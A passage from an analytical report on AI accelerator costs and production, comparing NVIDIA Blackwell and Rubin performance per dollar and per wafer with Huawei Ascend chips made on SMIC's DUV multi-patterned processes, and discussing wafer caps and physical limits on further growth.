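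If packaging and everything else cost as much as in a B200, a Rubin with cheap memory and a $20,000 wafer would cost about $8,300 to make and provide 17 TPP per manufacturing dollar. With expensive memory and a $26,000 wafer, it would cost about $19,100 and provide 7 TPP per dollar. In the more expensive case, it would provide 46% less 16-bit compute per manufacturing dollar than the B200 at its earlier memory prices. These figures are rough because a Rubin package probably costs more to assemble than a B200 package.

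NVIDIA sells its chips for much more than they cost to make. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* put the H100's gross margin above 85% in 2024, and an H200 that costs $3,480 to make and sells for $26,000 has a margin of 87%. NVIDIA's margin on complete products is probably lower than on the chips, because it sells most Blackwells as part of larger boards and compute trays.

With margins this large, AI companies could pay far more for wafers. At the yields assumed here, one wafer makes about 20.6 Rubins, which would sell for $1.1 million at $55,000 each. If the wafer price rose tenfold and NVIDIA passed on only the extra cost, a Rubin would cost 16–21% more. A cap on all advanced wafers, with no separate limit for AI, would therefore probably reduce phone processor production first, because AI chip designers could outbid phone makers.

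### What buyers have received since 2023

In August 2026, Epoch AI published a study of compute per buyer's dollar that covers 24 accelerators sold from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter it calculates

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

where Σ means adding up the results for all the chips. The outcome is an average weighted by spending, so a very cost-effective chip that few companies buy has little influence. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, buyers spent $32 billion of $60 billion on GB300s, each with 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. The average for all chips was also about 2.3.

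Inflation-adjusted performance per dollar rose from 0.56 TPP in early 2023 to 1.4 TPP in late 2025. The fitted trend is 49% growth a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), a doubling time of 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, the trend is 45% a year.

Average performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, because most of the money went to H100s and H200s, whose price fell slowly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. By the last quarter of 2025, when that move was mostly complete, it rose only about 2% from the previous quarter.

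The study's main limitation is that it measures price differently for different companies. For NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei chips, it uses the price customers pay, which includes the designer's profit. For Google and Amazon chips, it uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. Google's Trillium appears almost six times as cost-effective as the H100, which implies that Google pays about $4,000 for a chip with slightly less computing power. But an H200 costs NVIDIA only $3,480 to make, so most of Trillium's apparent advantage comes from including NVIDIA's profit in the H100's price.

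This affects the level of the average more than its growth. The same fit to only the A100, H100, H200, GB200 and GB300 gives growth of about 51% a year, close to the 49% for all 24 chips. But the problem may grow, because Google has begun selling TPUs to other companies. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI plans to count those TPUs at the price the customers pay, which would make TPUs look less cost-effective even though the hardware hadn't changed.

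The study also uses peak speeds, a single representative price for most chips, and the price of the accelerator without its server.

### Why the older estimate is 30%

Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, reports much slower growth. Epoch AI calculated that trend from the release prices of leading hardware, counting each chip model once regardless of how many units sold. It divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so each chip's price includes a share of the server.

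The estimates cover different periods, which probably explains much of the difference. Rahman's estimate dates from October 2024, just before Blackwell began shipping in volume. The newer study covers only three years, with one complete change of chip generation, and most of the growth came in the second half of that period. A long-run rate should also include the years in which buyers wait for the next generation.

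TPP also raises the newer figure because it counts the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic. If the B300 were compared with the other chips on 16-bit speed alone, the fitted growth would fall from 49% to about 40% a year.

Earlier data support a long-run rate near 30% a year. Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is 33% a year. The rate was 40% for GPUs commonly used in machine learning and 26% for the GPUs with the best performance per dollar in each month. The 40% may partly reflect researchers choosing better GPUs over time.

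Growth rates based on a single pair of chips vary widely. According to Epoch AI, the H100 cost six times as much as the 2016 P100 and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, which would be growth of 60% a year. The seventeenfold figure seems to compare 8-bit speed on the H100 with 16-bit speed on the P100. With both chips at 16 bits, the gain is about eightfold, or 41% a year, and that includes a one-time gain from the introduction of Tensor Cores.

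### Current prices for Blackwell and Rubin

Morgan Stanley estimates that NVIDIA will charge large cloud companies $55,000 per Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The bank's figure for 72 B300s is about $2.5 million, or $35,000 each, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. Epoch AI's study implies higher Blackwell prices, about $37,000 for a GB200 and $42,000 for a GB300.

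| Accelerator | Price | 16-bit gigaFLOP/s per dollar | TPP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, in 2025 | $26,000 | 38 | 0.61 |
| GB200 | $37,000 | 68 | 1.1 |
| GB300 | $35,000–42,000 | 60–71 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Rubin | $55,000 | 73 | 2.5 |

By Morgan Stanley's prices, a dollar buys 48% more TPP when spent on Rubins rather than B300s, but only 2% more 16-bit speed. A company that trains at 16 bits would gain almost nothing per dollar from choosing Rubins over B300s, apart from faster memory and lower running costs.

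Buyers of complete racks may do worse, because the rest of the rack has also become more expensive. Morgan Stanley estimates that a 72-GPU Rubin rack costs $7.8 million and a GB300 rack about $4 million. At those prices, the Rubin rack provides 20% more TPP per dollar but 18% less 16-bit speed per dollar. Bernstein estimates that expensive memory could push the Rubin rack to $9.1 million, which would reduce the gain in TPP per dollar to 3% over a $4 million GB300 rack.

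Other quotes suggest the opposite. A source told Tom's Hardware that a GB300 rack costs $6 million to $6.5 million and a Rubin rack $5 million to $7 million. Even with the cheapest GB300 rack and the most expensive Rubin rack, TPP per dollar would double. So the uncertainty about prices is larger than a typical year's growth, whereas we know Rubin's gain per accelerator fairly precisely from NVIDIA's published speeds.

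## Chinese accelerators on SMIC's 7 nm-class processes

NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD can buy wafers from TSMC. US export controls bar Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, from doing so, and it now depends mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC's wafers are the same size as TSMC's but provide much less computing power, so the same cap on wafer starts would allow much less compute in China than in the United States.

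### Printing fine lines with older machines

Without EUV machines, SMIC has to use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nm instead of 13.5 nm. In a single exposure, they can print parallel lines no closer than about 80 nm apart, center to center. The tightest lines on a 7 nm-class chip are less than half that distance apart.

SMIC closes the gap with multi-patterning, which builds up one layer in several rounds. In a common version, the factory prints guide lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the guides. This leaves two thin walls for every guide line, which halves the spacing. Repeating these steps halves it again. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, SMIC's newest process. They infer that SMIC starts with guides 128 nm apart and ends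 with transistor fins (the ridges of silicon that carry the current) 32 nm apart. The lowest wiring layer also seems to need quadruple patterning, and the next two need double patterning.

SMIC's N+3 is surprisingly dense, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is 5% more than TSMC's N6, whose lowest wiring layer needs only double patterning, but still well below TSMC's 5 nm process, at about 138 million, and N3P, at 224 million.

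The extra rounds cause three problems. First, each one can leave particles or damage behind, and each pattern has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* says that alignment errors get worse as multi-patterning becomes more aggressive. Second, the wafer spends longer in the factory. TechInsights' *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* says that TSMC and Intel both made 7 nm chips without EUV, but with longer cycle times and probably lower yields. Third, every additional exposure takes up time on an expensive machine, so the same equipment finishes fewer wafers.

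Large dies lose the most yield to the added defects. Suppose, as an invented example, that each extra step adds 0.002 chip-killing defects per cm² and that a process needs 30 extra steps. The yield of a 665 mm² die would fall by a third under the Poisson formula, and that of a 400 mm² die by a fifth.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Those two sizes roughly match Huawei's dies. The Ascend 910B has one die of about 665 mm², and the 910C combines two of them. For the 2026 Ascend 950, Huawei switched to two dies of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks it did this to improve yields.

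| Accelerator | Process | Compute dies | Area per die (mm²) | 16-bit dense (teraFLOP/s) | 8-bit dense | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | SMIC N+2 or TSMC 7 nm | 1 | 665 | about 330 | – | about 5,300 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | SMIC N+2 or TSMC 7 nm | 2 | 665 | 750–800 | – | 12,000–12,800 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | SMIC N+3 | 2 | 400 | 500 (assumed) | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
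| Ascend 950DT | SMIC N+3 | 2 | 400 | 500 (assumed) | 1,000 | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| H100, for comparison | TSMC 4N | 1 | 814 | 989 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 |

The 910B's speed is estimated from Epoch AI's description of it as about three times weaker than an H100. For the 910C, SemiAnalysis gives 300 petaFLOP/s for a system of 384 chips, and the calculations below use the resulting 781 teraFLOP/s per chip. The 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so its TPP is calculated from its 16-bit speed. The 950's 16-bit speed is assumed to be half its 8-bit speed.

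Huawei's newest accelerator is weaker than its predecessor. The Council on Foreign Relations noticed this in Huawei's roadmap and suggested it could be a sign of manufacturing problems. The two versions of the 950 use the same compute dies but different memory. The 950PR probably uses something close to ordinary phone memory, because Huawei can't get enough HBM.

Cambricon, another Chinese designer, has SMIC make its Siyuan 590 and 690 chips on N+2. Both chips are missing from the table because their die sizes and dense speeds are not well established.

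### What the yield estimates count

SMIC does not publish its yields, and outside estimates range from 20% to 40%. Tsai and Li cite the Financial Times' figures in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Wccftech reported Mizuho's estimate, as well as Morgan Stanley's in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Tom's Hardware reported the two lowest figures in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* and a later article on Cambricon.

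| Origin of the estimate | Date | Chip | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed source | 2024 | Ascend 910B | 20% |
| Financial Times | February 2025 | Ascend 910C | nearly 40%, with a target of 60% |
| Mizuho | 2025 | Ascend 910 series | about 30% |
| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | Ascend 910B | 30%, rising to 70% by 2027 |
| Bloomberg | late 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies | about 20% |

These percentages may not measure the same thing. Tom's Hardware doubts the 20% for the 910B because production at that yield would make no financial sense, and suspects that the figure was garbled between the source and the reporter. Perhaps 20% of the dies were perfect and Huawei sold many of the others with some cores switched off. A Cambricon die also fails if it misses its target frequency or voltage, and the company could sell some of those dies as slower products.

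The 910C's 40% yield is also ambiguous because each package needs two good dies. If the figure refers to single dies, it is only a modest improvement on 30%. If it refers to finished packages assembled from untested dies, the yield per die would be 63% (the square root of 0.40). Huawei would have little reason to skip testing dies before assembly, so the figure more likely refers to single dies.

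A yield of 30% for a 665 mm² die corresponds to 0.18 fatal defects per cm², assuming that defects are random and Huawei doesn't salvage partly defective dies. That is twice the 0.09 that TSMC reported early in N7's production. If Huawei does salvage dies, SMIC's defect density is higher than 0.18.

### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei's sales are weak evidence of SMIC's yields, because TSMC made many of the dies. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies, usable in both the 910B and the 910C.

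At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. Each has room for about 80 dies of 665 mm², or 4 million in all, so 2.9 million good dies would be a yield of about 72%. The count of 2.9 million may also rest on an assumed yield. Still, 72% is about what one would expect from TSMC on a mature process, and about twice the estimates for SMIC.

By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs, according to Epoch AI's sales data. These contain 2.4 million dies. If 80% of packages worked, as Epoch AI assumes for these chips, Huawei used about 3 million dies to make them. TSMC's dies alone could have covered nearly all of that. SMIC certainly made some of the dies, but the number of Ascends sold before 2026 doesn't show how many.

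### Compute per SMIC wafer

The calculation for dies that SMIC makes is the same as for NVIDIA's. The low case uses a 30% yield for the 910C's dies, close to the 2025 estimates, and the high case uses Morgan Stanley's forecast of 70% for 2027. At the defect densities these yields imply, the 950's smaller dies would have yields of 48% and 81%, and about 143 fit on a wafer. The H100 and Rubin rows use the earlier assumption that two thirds of the 63 dies on a wafer are sellable.

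| Wafer | Yield | Sellable dies | 16-bit petaFLOP/s | TPP | TPP, relative to an H100 wafer | 16-bit, relative to a Rubin wafer | TPP, relative to a Rubin wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, low | 30% | 24 | 9.4 | 150,000 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 910C, high | 70% | 56 | 21.9 | 350,000 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 950, low | 48% | 69 | 17.3 | 276,000 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 950, high | 81% | 115 | 28.8 | 460,000 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
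| H100 | 67% | 42 | 41.5 | 665,000 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Rubin | 67% | 42 | 84.0 | 2,940,000 | 4.42 | 1 | 1 |

An SMIC wafer provides between a quarter and two thirds of the computing power of an H100 wafer. It provides 11–34% of a Rubin wafer's computing power at 16 bits and 5–16% of its TPP.

Although each 950 has less TPP than a 910C, a wafer of 950s has 84% more TPP than a wafer of 910Cs at the low yields, mainly because more of the silicon ends up in usable dies. This assumes that N+3 has no more defects than N+2, which is optimistic for a newer process with tighter layers. But even if only 30% of the 950's dies were sellable, a wafer of them would still have about 15% more TPP.

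### Node, design and yield

The gap in compute between two wafers is the product of the ratios for transistor density, design and sellable silicon area. N+2's density, about 93 million transistors per mm², follows from Ahmad and Wagner's finding that N+3's basic circuit cell is 9.5% smaller than N+2's in each dimension.

| Comparison | Node: transistor density | Design, clock and power | Faster 8- and 4-bit arithmetic | Sellable silicon per wafer | Total gap in TPP |
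|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 over 910C, low yield | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| H100 over 910C, high yield | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.9 |
| Rubin over 950, low yield | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 10.7 |
| Rubin over 950, high yield | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 6.4 |

Yield accounts for the largest part of the 910C's gap to the H100 in the low case and none of it in the high case. It matters much less in the gap between the 950 and Rubin, where node and design each contribute a factor of two and Rubin's unusually fast low-precision arithmetic contributes slightly more. Better yields alone can't close either gap. If every 910C die on a wafer worked, the wafer would provide 75% as much computing power as a wafer of H100s. A 950 wafer on which every die worked would provide 86% as much as an H100 wafer and 19% as much as a Rubin wafer in TPP.

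The effects of node and design are hard to separate, because a better process also allows faster clocks at the same power. Some of the gain attributed to design in the table therefore comes from TSMC's process. Ahmad and Wagner found that the efficiency gap between Huawei's phone processor and its rivals is even wider than the performance gap.

Huawei's design compares well with older 7 nm-class chips. The 910C delivers 0.59 teraFLOP/s of 16-bit compute per mm², compared with 0.38 for the A100, which TSMC makes on N7. A wafer of 910Cs would match the total compute of a wafer of A100s at a 910C yield of about 42%, close to the yield the Financial Times reported.

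### Production in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of two. The Financial Times reported a plan for 400,000 Ascend chips, of which 100,000 would be 910Cs. Mizuho expected more than 700,000, and Patel and colleagues expected 805,000, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips: 750,000 of the 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the 910C. Together they would provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch expects from NVIDIA. Epoch calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speed, or from 16-bit speed for the 910C.

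The average Ascend chip is becoming less powerful. Assuming Patel and colleagues' mix of chip models, Huawei's 2025 production comes to roughly 550,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.68 per chip, and the average falls to 0.59 in 2026. A unit cap fixed at Huawei's 2025 output would therefore have allowed 13% less computing power in 2026, whereas a unit cap on NVIDIA's chips allows more computing power over time.

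Memory limits Ascend production far more than SMIC's wafer capacity does. At the yields assumed here, and with 80% of packages working, all 1.5 million Ascends would need only 42,000 to 84,000 wafers, even if SMIC made every die. Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's capacity for 7 nm-class and better processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. That is roughly 630,000 wafers over 2026, of which Ascends would use 7–13%. If SMIC used all those wafers for 950s and Huawei had enough memory, the chips would provide 9 to 15 million H100-equivalents a year. A wafer cap set at SMIC's full capacity would therefore leave room for a tenfold increase in Ascend production.

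Patel and colleagues expected in 2025 that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI's higher estimate depends on Huawei having used slower memory for half of its output. It also includes chips with smuggled memory, which Epoch AI calls highly speculative. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could have made about 240,000 950DTs.

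Manufacturing has nonetheless improved in 2026. N+3 has moved from phone processors to accelerators. SMIC is also licensing both N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, at the government's direction, so an inspector would have to watch more factories. SMIC itself has little room to make more chips, having run at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, according to James (2026), *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. More capacity for Ascends would have to come from new production lines or from other customers.

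Demand for the new chips also seems strong. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned data centre with at least 160,000 950DTs. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, and is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's existing data centre at Horinger, in the same region, is coincidentally also estimated at 81,000 H100-equivalents. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's November report on the site. Epoch AI counted and measured the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, then used their estimated cooling capacity to work out how much power the computers inside can draw. Moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers suggested that three of the four buildings equipped for AI were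 running.

The images can't show which chips are inside. Epoch AI assumed the buildings held the chips that Huawei was selling about four months earlier, which gave an estimate of 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so Epoch AI's report is a plausibility check on the production estimates, not an independent measurement. A large site is compatible with those estimates, since Horinger would have used only about 11% of the 910Cs sold by March.

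Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only 7% of the computing power of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a building with Ascend 950s opens.

The chips at Horinger contain about 218,000 compute dies. If SMIC had made them all, they would have taken about 9,100 wafers at a 30% yield or 3,900 at 70%, before packaging losses. The same computing power would take about 1,900 wafers of H100s, or 440 wafers of Rubins by TPP.

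### Equal wafer quotas

Suppose an agreement allowed China and Taiwan 10,000 AI wafers each. TSMC could turn its share into Rubins totaling 1.82 million H100-equivalents by TPP, if 98% of its packages worked. SMIC could turn its share into Ascends totaling 76,000 to 232,000 H100-equivalents, if 80% of its packages worked. China would probably not accept such a quota as equal. An equal quota in H100-equivalents would instead let SMIC start 8 to 24 times as many wafers as TSMC.

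The ratio would also keep changing. If SMIC's yield on 665 mm² dies rose from 30% to 70% in two years, as Morgan Stanley forecast, compute per wafer would grow 53% a year without any change in the chip. For the 950's smaller dies, the same drop in defects would add 29% a year. NVIDIA's TPP per wafer has grown 45% a year since the H100, so the gap between Rubin's successors and the 950 could widen even while SMIC's yields improved. SMIC can also make this gain only once, because at a yield of 81%, eliminating every remaining defect would add 24%.

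Huawei's further plans would help it more under a unit cap than under a wafer cap. Its roadmap quadruples the speed per accelerator from the 950 to the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to raise transistor density by only 20%, so most of the increase would have to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Each 970 would then use much more wafer area than a 950.

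## Physical limits on further growth per accelerator

Since the H100, NVIDIA has increased 16-bit speed per accelerator by 42% a year with a second die, denser transistors, faster clocks and more power. There are physical reasons to expect slower growth. Dies can't get much larger, transistors are shrinking more slowly, number formats can't get much shorter than 4 bits, and packages are hard to cool. Chipmakers have a response to each limit, but several of these responses only put more silicon into each accelerator without increasing computing power per wafer.

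### Die area

The reticle limit is 858 mm² (26 by 33 mm), and NVIDIA's dies already fill most of it. The next generation of lithography machines, called high-NA EUV, would make the limit tighter. These machines collect light over a wider angle than today's EUV machines, which lets them print finer lines. But their optics shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold, so a patterned plate of the same size prints a field of only 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm², which is too small for an H100 die.

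The smaller field of High-NA machines won't affect TSMC's customers soon. TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reports that TSMC plans to make chips on its A12 and A13 processes, both due in 2029, without these machines. A smaller field also doesn't necessarily reduce computing power per wafer, because smaller dies waste less silicon.

Chipmakers usually get around the reticle limit by putting more dies in a package. TSMC (2026) now produces packages with a base layer 5.5 times the reticle limit. It plans to follow these in 2028 with a version 14 times the limit, with room for about 10 large compute dies and 20 memory stacks, and in 2029 with a wafer-sized system 40 times the limit.

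Packaging has already contributed a lot. I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore's Law Slows* (2025) cites an estimate by DIGITIMES analyst Tony Huang that moving from 28 nm to TSMC's A16 process raises compute per reticle area about 80-fold, or about 320-fold with advanced packaging. TSMC began producing 28 nm chips in 2011 and plans A16 for 2027, so the gains average about 31% a year without advanced packaging and 43% with it.

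### The cancelled four-die Rubin Ultra

NVIDIA's plans for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin due in 2027, are a good test of how quickly packages can grow. In March 2026, NVIDIA showed a version with four compute dies and a terabyte of memory (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*). Two weeks later, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cited a Taiwanese newspaper report that factory planning was still based on two dies. On 30 June, SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die version. Shilov's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (2026) attributes the cancellation to manufacturing concerns.

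The four-die Rubin Ultra would have needed a package roughly 7.5 to 8 times the reticle limit, compared with 5.5 in current production. According to *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议* (龙, 2026), the base of the package warped in several directions, so the compute dies didn't make full contact with it. TSMC's 2025 roadmap included a 9.5-reticle version for 2027, but Converge Digest lists it with up to 12 memory stacks, fewer than the 16 planned for the four-die Rubin Ultra.

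TSMC is also working on replacing the round base wafer with a rectangular panel, which wastes less area. A square package with 14 times the area of the reticle limit would be about 110 mm wide. Only three of these fit on a 300 mm wafer, covering half its area. A panel of 750 by 620 mm, the largest size under discussion, fits 30 of them, covering 77% of its area. The panels were not due in volume until late 2028 or the first half of 2029, too late for Rubin Ultra.

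The remaining two-die version has roughly half the real-world performance of the cancelled one, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*. If its dies are no faster than Rubin's, 16-bit speed per accelerator will have grown 32% a year from the H100 to 2027. With four such dies, it would have grown 52% a year. Growth per wafer would be 15% a year in both cases.

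NVIDIA doesn't seem to be ordering less silicon as a result. TrendForce reported that NVIDIA had shifted some wafer capacity to Blackwell rather than cutting orders, and one critic of the SemiAnalysis report said the number of chips had not changed. Wccftech cites analysts who think NVIDIA is only moving the connection between dies from the package to the circuit board. Under a unit cap, the same silicon would then count as twice as many accelerators.

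NVIDIA has said little about the change. Its July statement that "our roadmap is intact" responded to a different report, that faults in a large circuit board had delayed Kyber, the 144-package rack planned for Rubin Ultra (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive at the time, did not address that delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). After NVIDIA's November earnings call, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) still gave 2027 for Rubin Ultra and 2028 for its successor, Feynman, which settles the planned year but not the number of dies.

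Even the memory was undecided in August. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that NVIDIA was considering stacks of 8 memory layers instead of 12, as well as HBM4 instead of the faster HBM4E. Liu and Liu's *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea* reports that NVIDIA was testing at least three versions. With 8 layers, the same supply of memory dies would be enough for 50% more accelerators, each with a third less memory.

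The choice between HBM4 and HBM4E matters more for memory speed. HBM4E would carry 14 to 16 gigabits per second on each connection, and improved HBM4 would carry 11 to 12. With eight stacks, as in Rubin, HBM4E would provide 29 to 33 TB/s and improved HBM4 would provide 23 to 25 TB/s, compared with Rubin's 19 to 22 TB/s. Rubin Ultra may therefore improve usable compute even if its peak compute speed hardly changes.

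### Transistor density

From the V100 to Rubin, transistor density grew about 26% a year. The gains that TSMC states for its next processes are much smaller.

| Process | Compared with | Volume production | Chip density | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3E | N5 | 2023 | 1.3× | +18% | about a third less |
| N3P (Rubin) | N3E | 2024 | 1.04× | +5% | 5–10% less |
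| N2 | N3E | 2025 | 1.15× | +10–15% | 25–30% less |
| A16 | N2P | 2027 | 1.07–1.10× | +8–10% | 15–20% less |
| A14 | N2 | 2028 | 1.2× | +10–15% | 25–30% less |
| A13 | A14 | 2029 | 1.06× | – | – |

The A16 and A14 figures are from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. The A13 figure is TSMC's 6% area saving converted to density. N2P is a refined N2 with about the same density.

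A chip made on A16 would be 1.18 to 1.22 times as dense as one made on N3P (1.15 ÷ 1.04, times 1.07 to 1.10). Jon Peddie Research reports that NVIDIA will use A16 for Feynman in 2028. Density would therefore grow only 9–10% a year between Rubin and Feynman.

"Chip density" is the average density of a mixed chip that is 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits. Memory has slowed the growth of this average. TSMC's standard memory cell measured 0.027 square micrometres on N7 and 0.021 on N5. It stayed at 0.021 on N3E, even though logic became about 1.6 times as dense. If memory fills 30% of a die on N5, it fills about 39% of the smaller N3E version.

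These cells, called SRAM, have six transistors each and were already about as compact as the process allowed. TSMC shrank its logic partly by using fewer fins per transistor, but the densest memory cells already had one fin per transistor. The transistors in a cell also have to match closely. Random differences between them matter more as they get smaller, and a badly matched cell can lose its data at low voltage.

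Memory is shrinking slightly again now that TSMC has replaced fins with nanosheets, thin horizontal layers of silicon. Wccftech reports that A16 increases both logic and SRAM density by up to 8–10%. For A14, Tom's Hardware lists gains of 23% in logic density and 20% in chip density, which implies that memory and analog circuits together become about 17% denser.

Larger gains may come from stacking transistors on top of each other. TSMC has demonstrated memory cells with stacked transistors that are roughly 30% smaller than comparable nanosheet cells, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution*, but they are unlikely to matter before 2030. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says that developing a node and scaling it to high volume now takes five to seven years (TrendForce, 2026). A process that TSMC started developing in 2026 would reach high volume in 2031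 at the earliest.

Chipmakers can also get more out of each wafer by moving parts of the chip off the main layer. The A16 process, for example, puts the power wiring on the back of the silicon, which leaves more room for signal wiring on the front and, according to TSMC, greatly reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors.

heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* reports that Feynman will have its compute dies stacked instead of side by side. Stacking makes the package smaller and the connections shorter, but it mostly doesn't save wafer area, because two stacked dies take up as much of a wafer as two separate ones.

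Stacking compute dies on a base die that holds the cache, as AMD does, is a partial exception. If memory takes up 30% of a compute die, moving all of it to a base die makes room for 1.43 times as much arithmetic. The memory still needs silicon, but on an older process that a cap on advanced wafers might not cover.

### Shorter numbers

Rubin's TPP is 2.2 times the figure calculated from its 16-bit speed, because NVIDIA made 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic disproportionately fast. After 4 bits, the number of bits can be halved only twice more, to 2 and then to 1. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two.

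Training at 4 bits already works in some large tests. In 2025, NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in its own 4-bit format, and reported accuracy close to that of 8-bit training. It kept some layers at higher precision. In the 4-bit format, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average.

The evidence for number formats below 4 bits is weaker. Microsoft's BitNet models restrict each weight to −1, 0 or 1, which is about 1.58 bits. In Microsoft's tests, a BitNet model with 3 billion weights matched a 16-bit model of the same size. But the weights still multiplied 8-bit values, so a matrix unit that multiplies pairs of 2-bit numbers would not suit this method. Training also kept a more precise copy of the weights.

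Shorter number formats also don't raise TPP by themselves. NVIDIA could raise it by further speeding up only 4-bit arithmetic, as it did with the B300. This would increase TPP per accelerator and per wafer by the same proportion, but wouldn't help developers who need 16 bits.

### Power and heat

Maximum power per package rose 22% a year from the V100 (300 watts) to Rubin (1,800 watts), and has risen 27% a year since the H100. If power stopped rising and 16-bit speed per watt kept improving at the 12% a year seen since the H100, speed per accelerator would grow only 12% a year.

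| Accelerator | Maximum power (watts) | Watts per cm² of processor silicon |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 300 | 37 |
| A100 | 400 | 48 |
| H100 | 700 | 86 |
| B200 | 1,200 | 70–75 |
| B300 | 1,400 | 82–88 |
| Rubin, at 1,800 W | 1,800 | 105–113 |
| Rubin, at 2,300 W | 2,300 | 134–144 |

These figures slightly overstate the heat from the processor, because the package's power includes its memory. The B200 had a lower power density than the H100 because its second die spread the heat over twice the area. Rubin has no more area than the B200, so all of its extra power increased the density.

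Getting heat from the transistors into the cooling water is harder than carrying it away, because each layer in between adds to the temperature difference. Water that warms by 10 °C as it passes a 1,800-watt package has to flow at only 2.6 litres per minute to remove the heat.

Suppose the silicon gets 0.3 °C hotter than the water for every watt per cm², an invented but realistic value. At 110 watts per cm², Rubin's silicon would be 33 °C hotter than the water. NVIDIA designs its Rubin racks for water of up to 45 °C, so the silicon would reach 78 °C. Two such dies stacked together would give off 220 watts per cm² and reach 111 °C, too hot for reliable operation. The heat from the lower die would also have to pass through the upper one.

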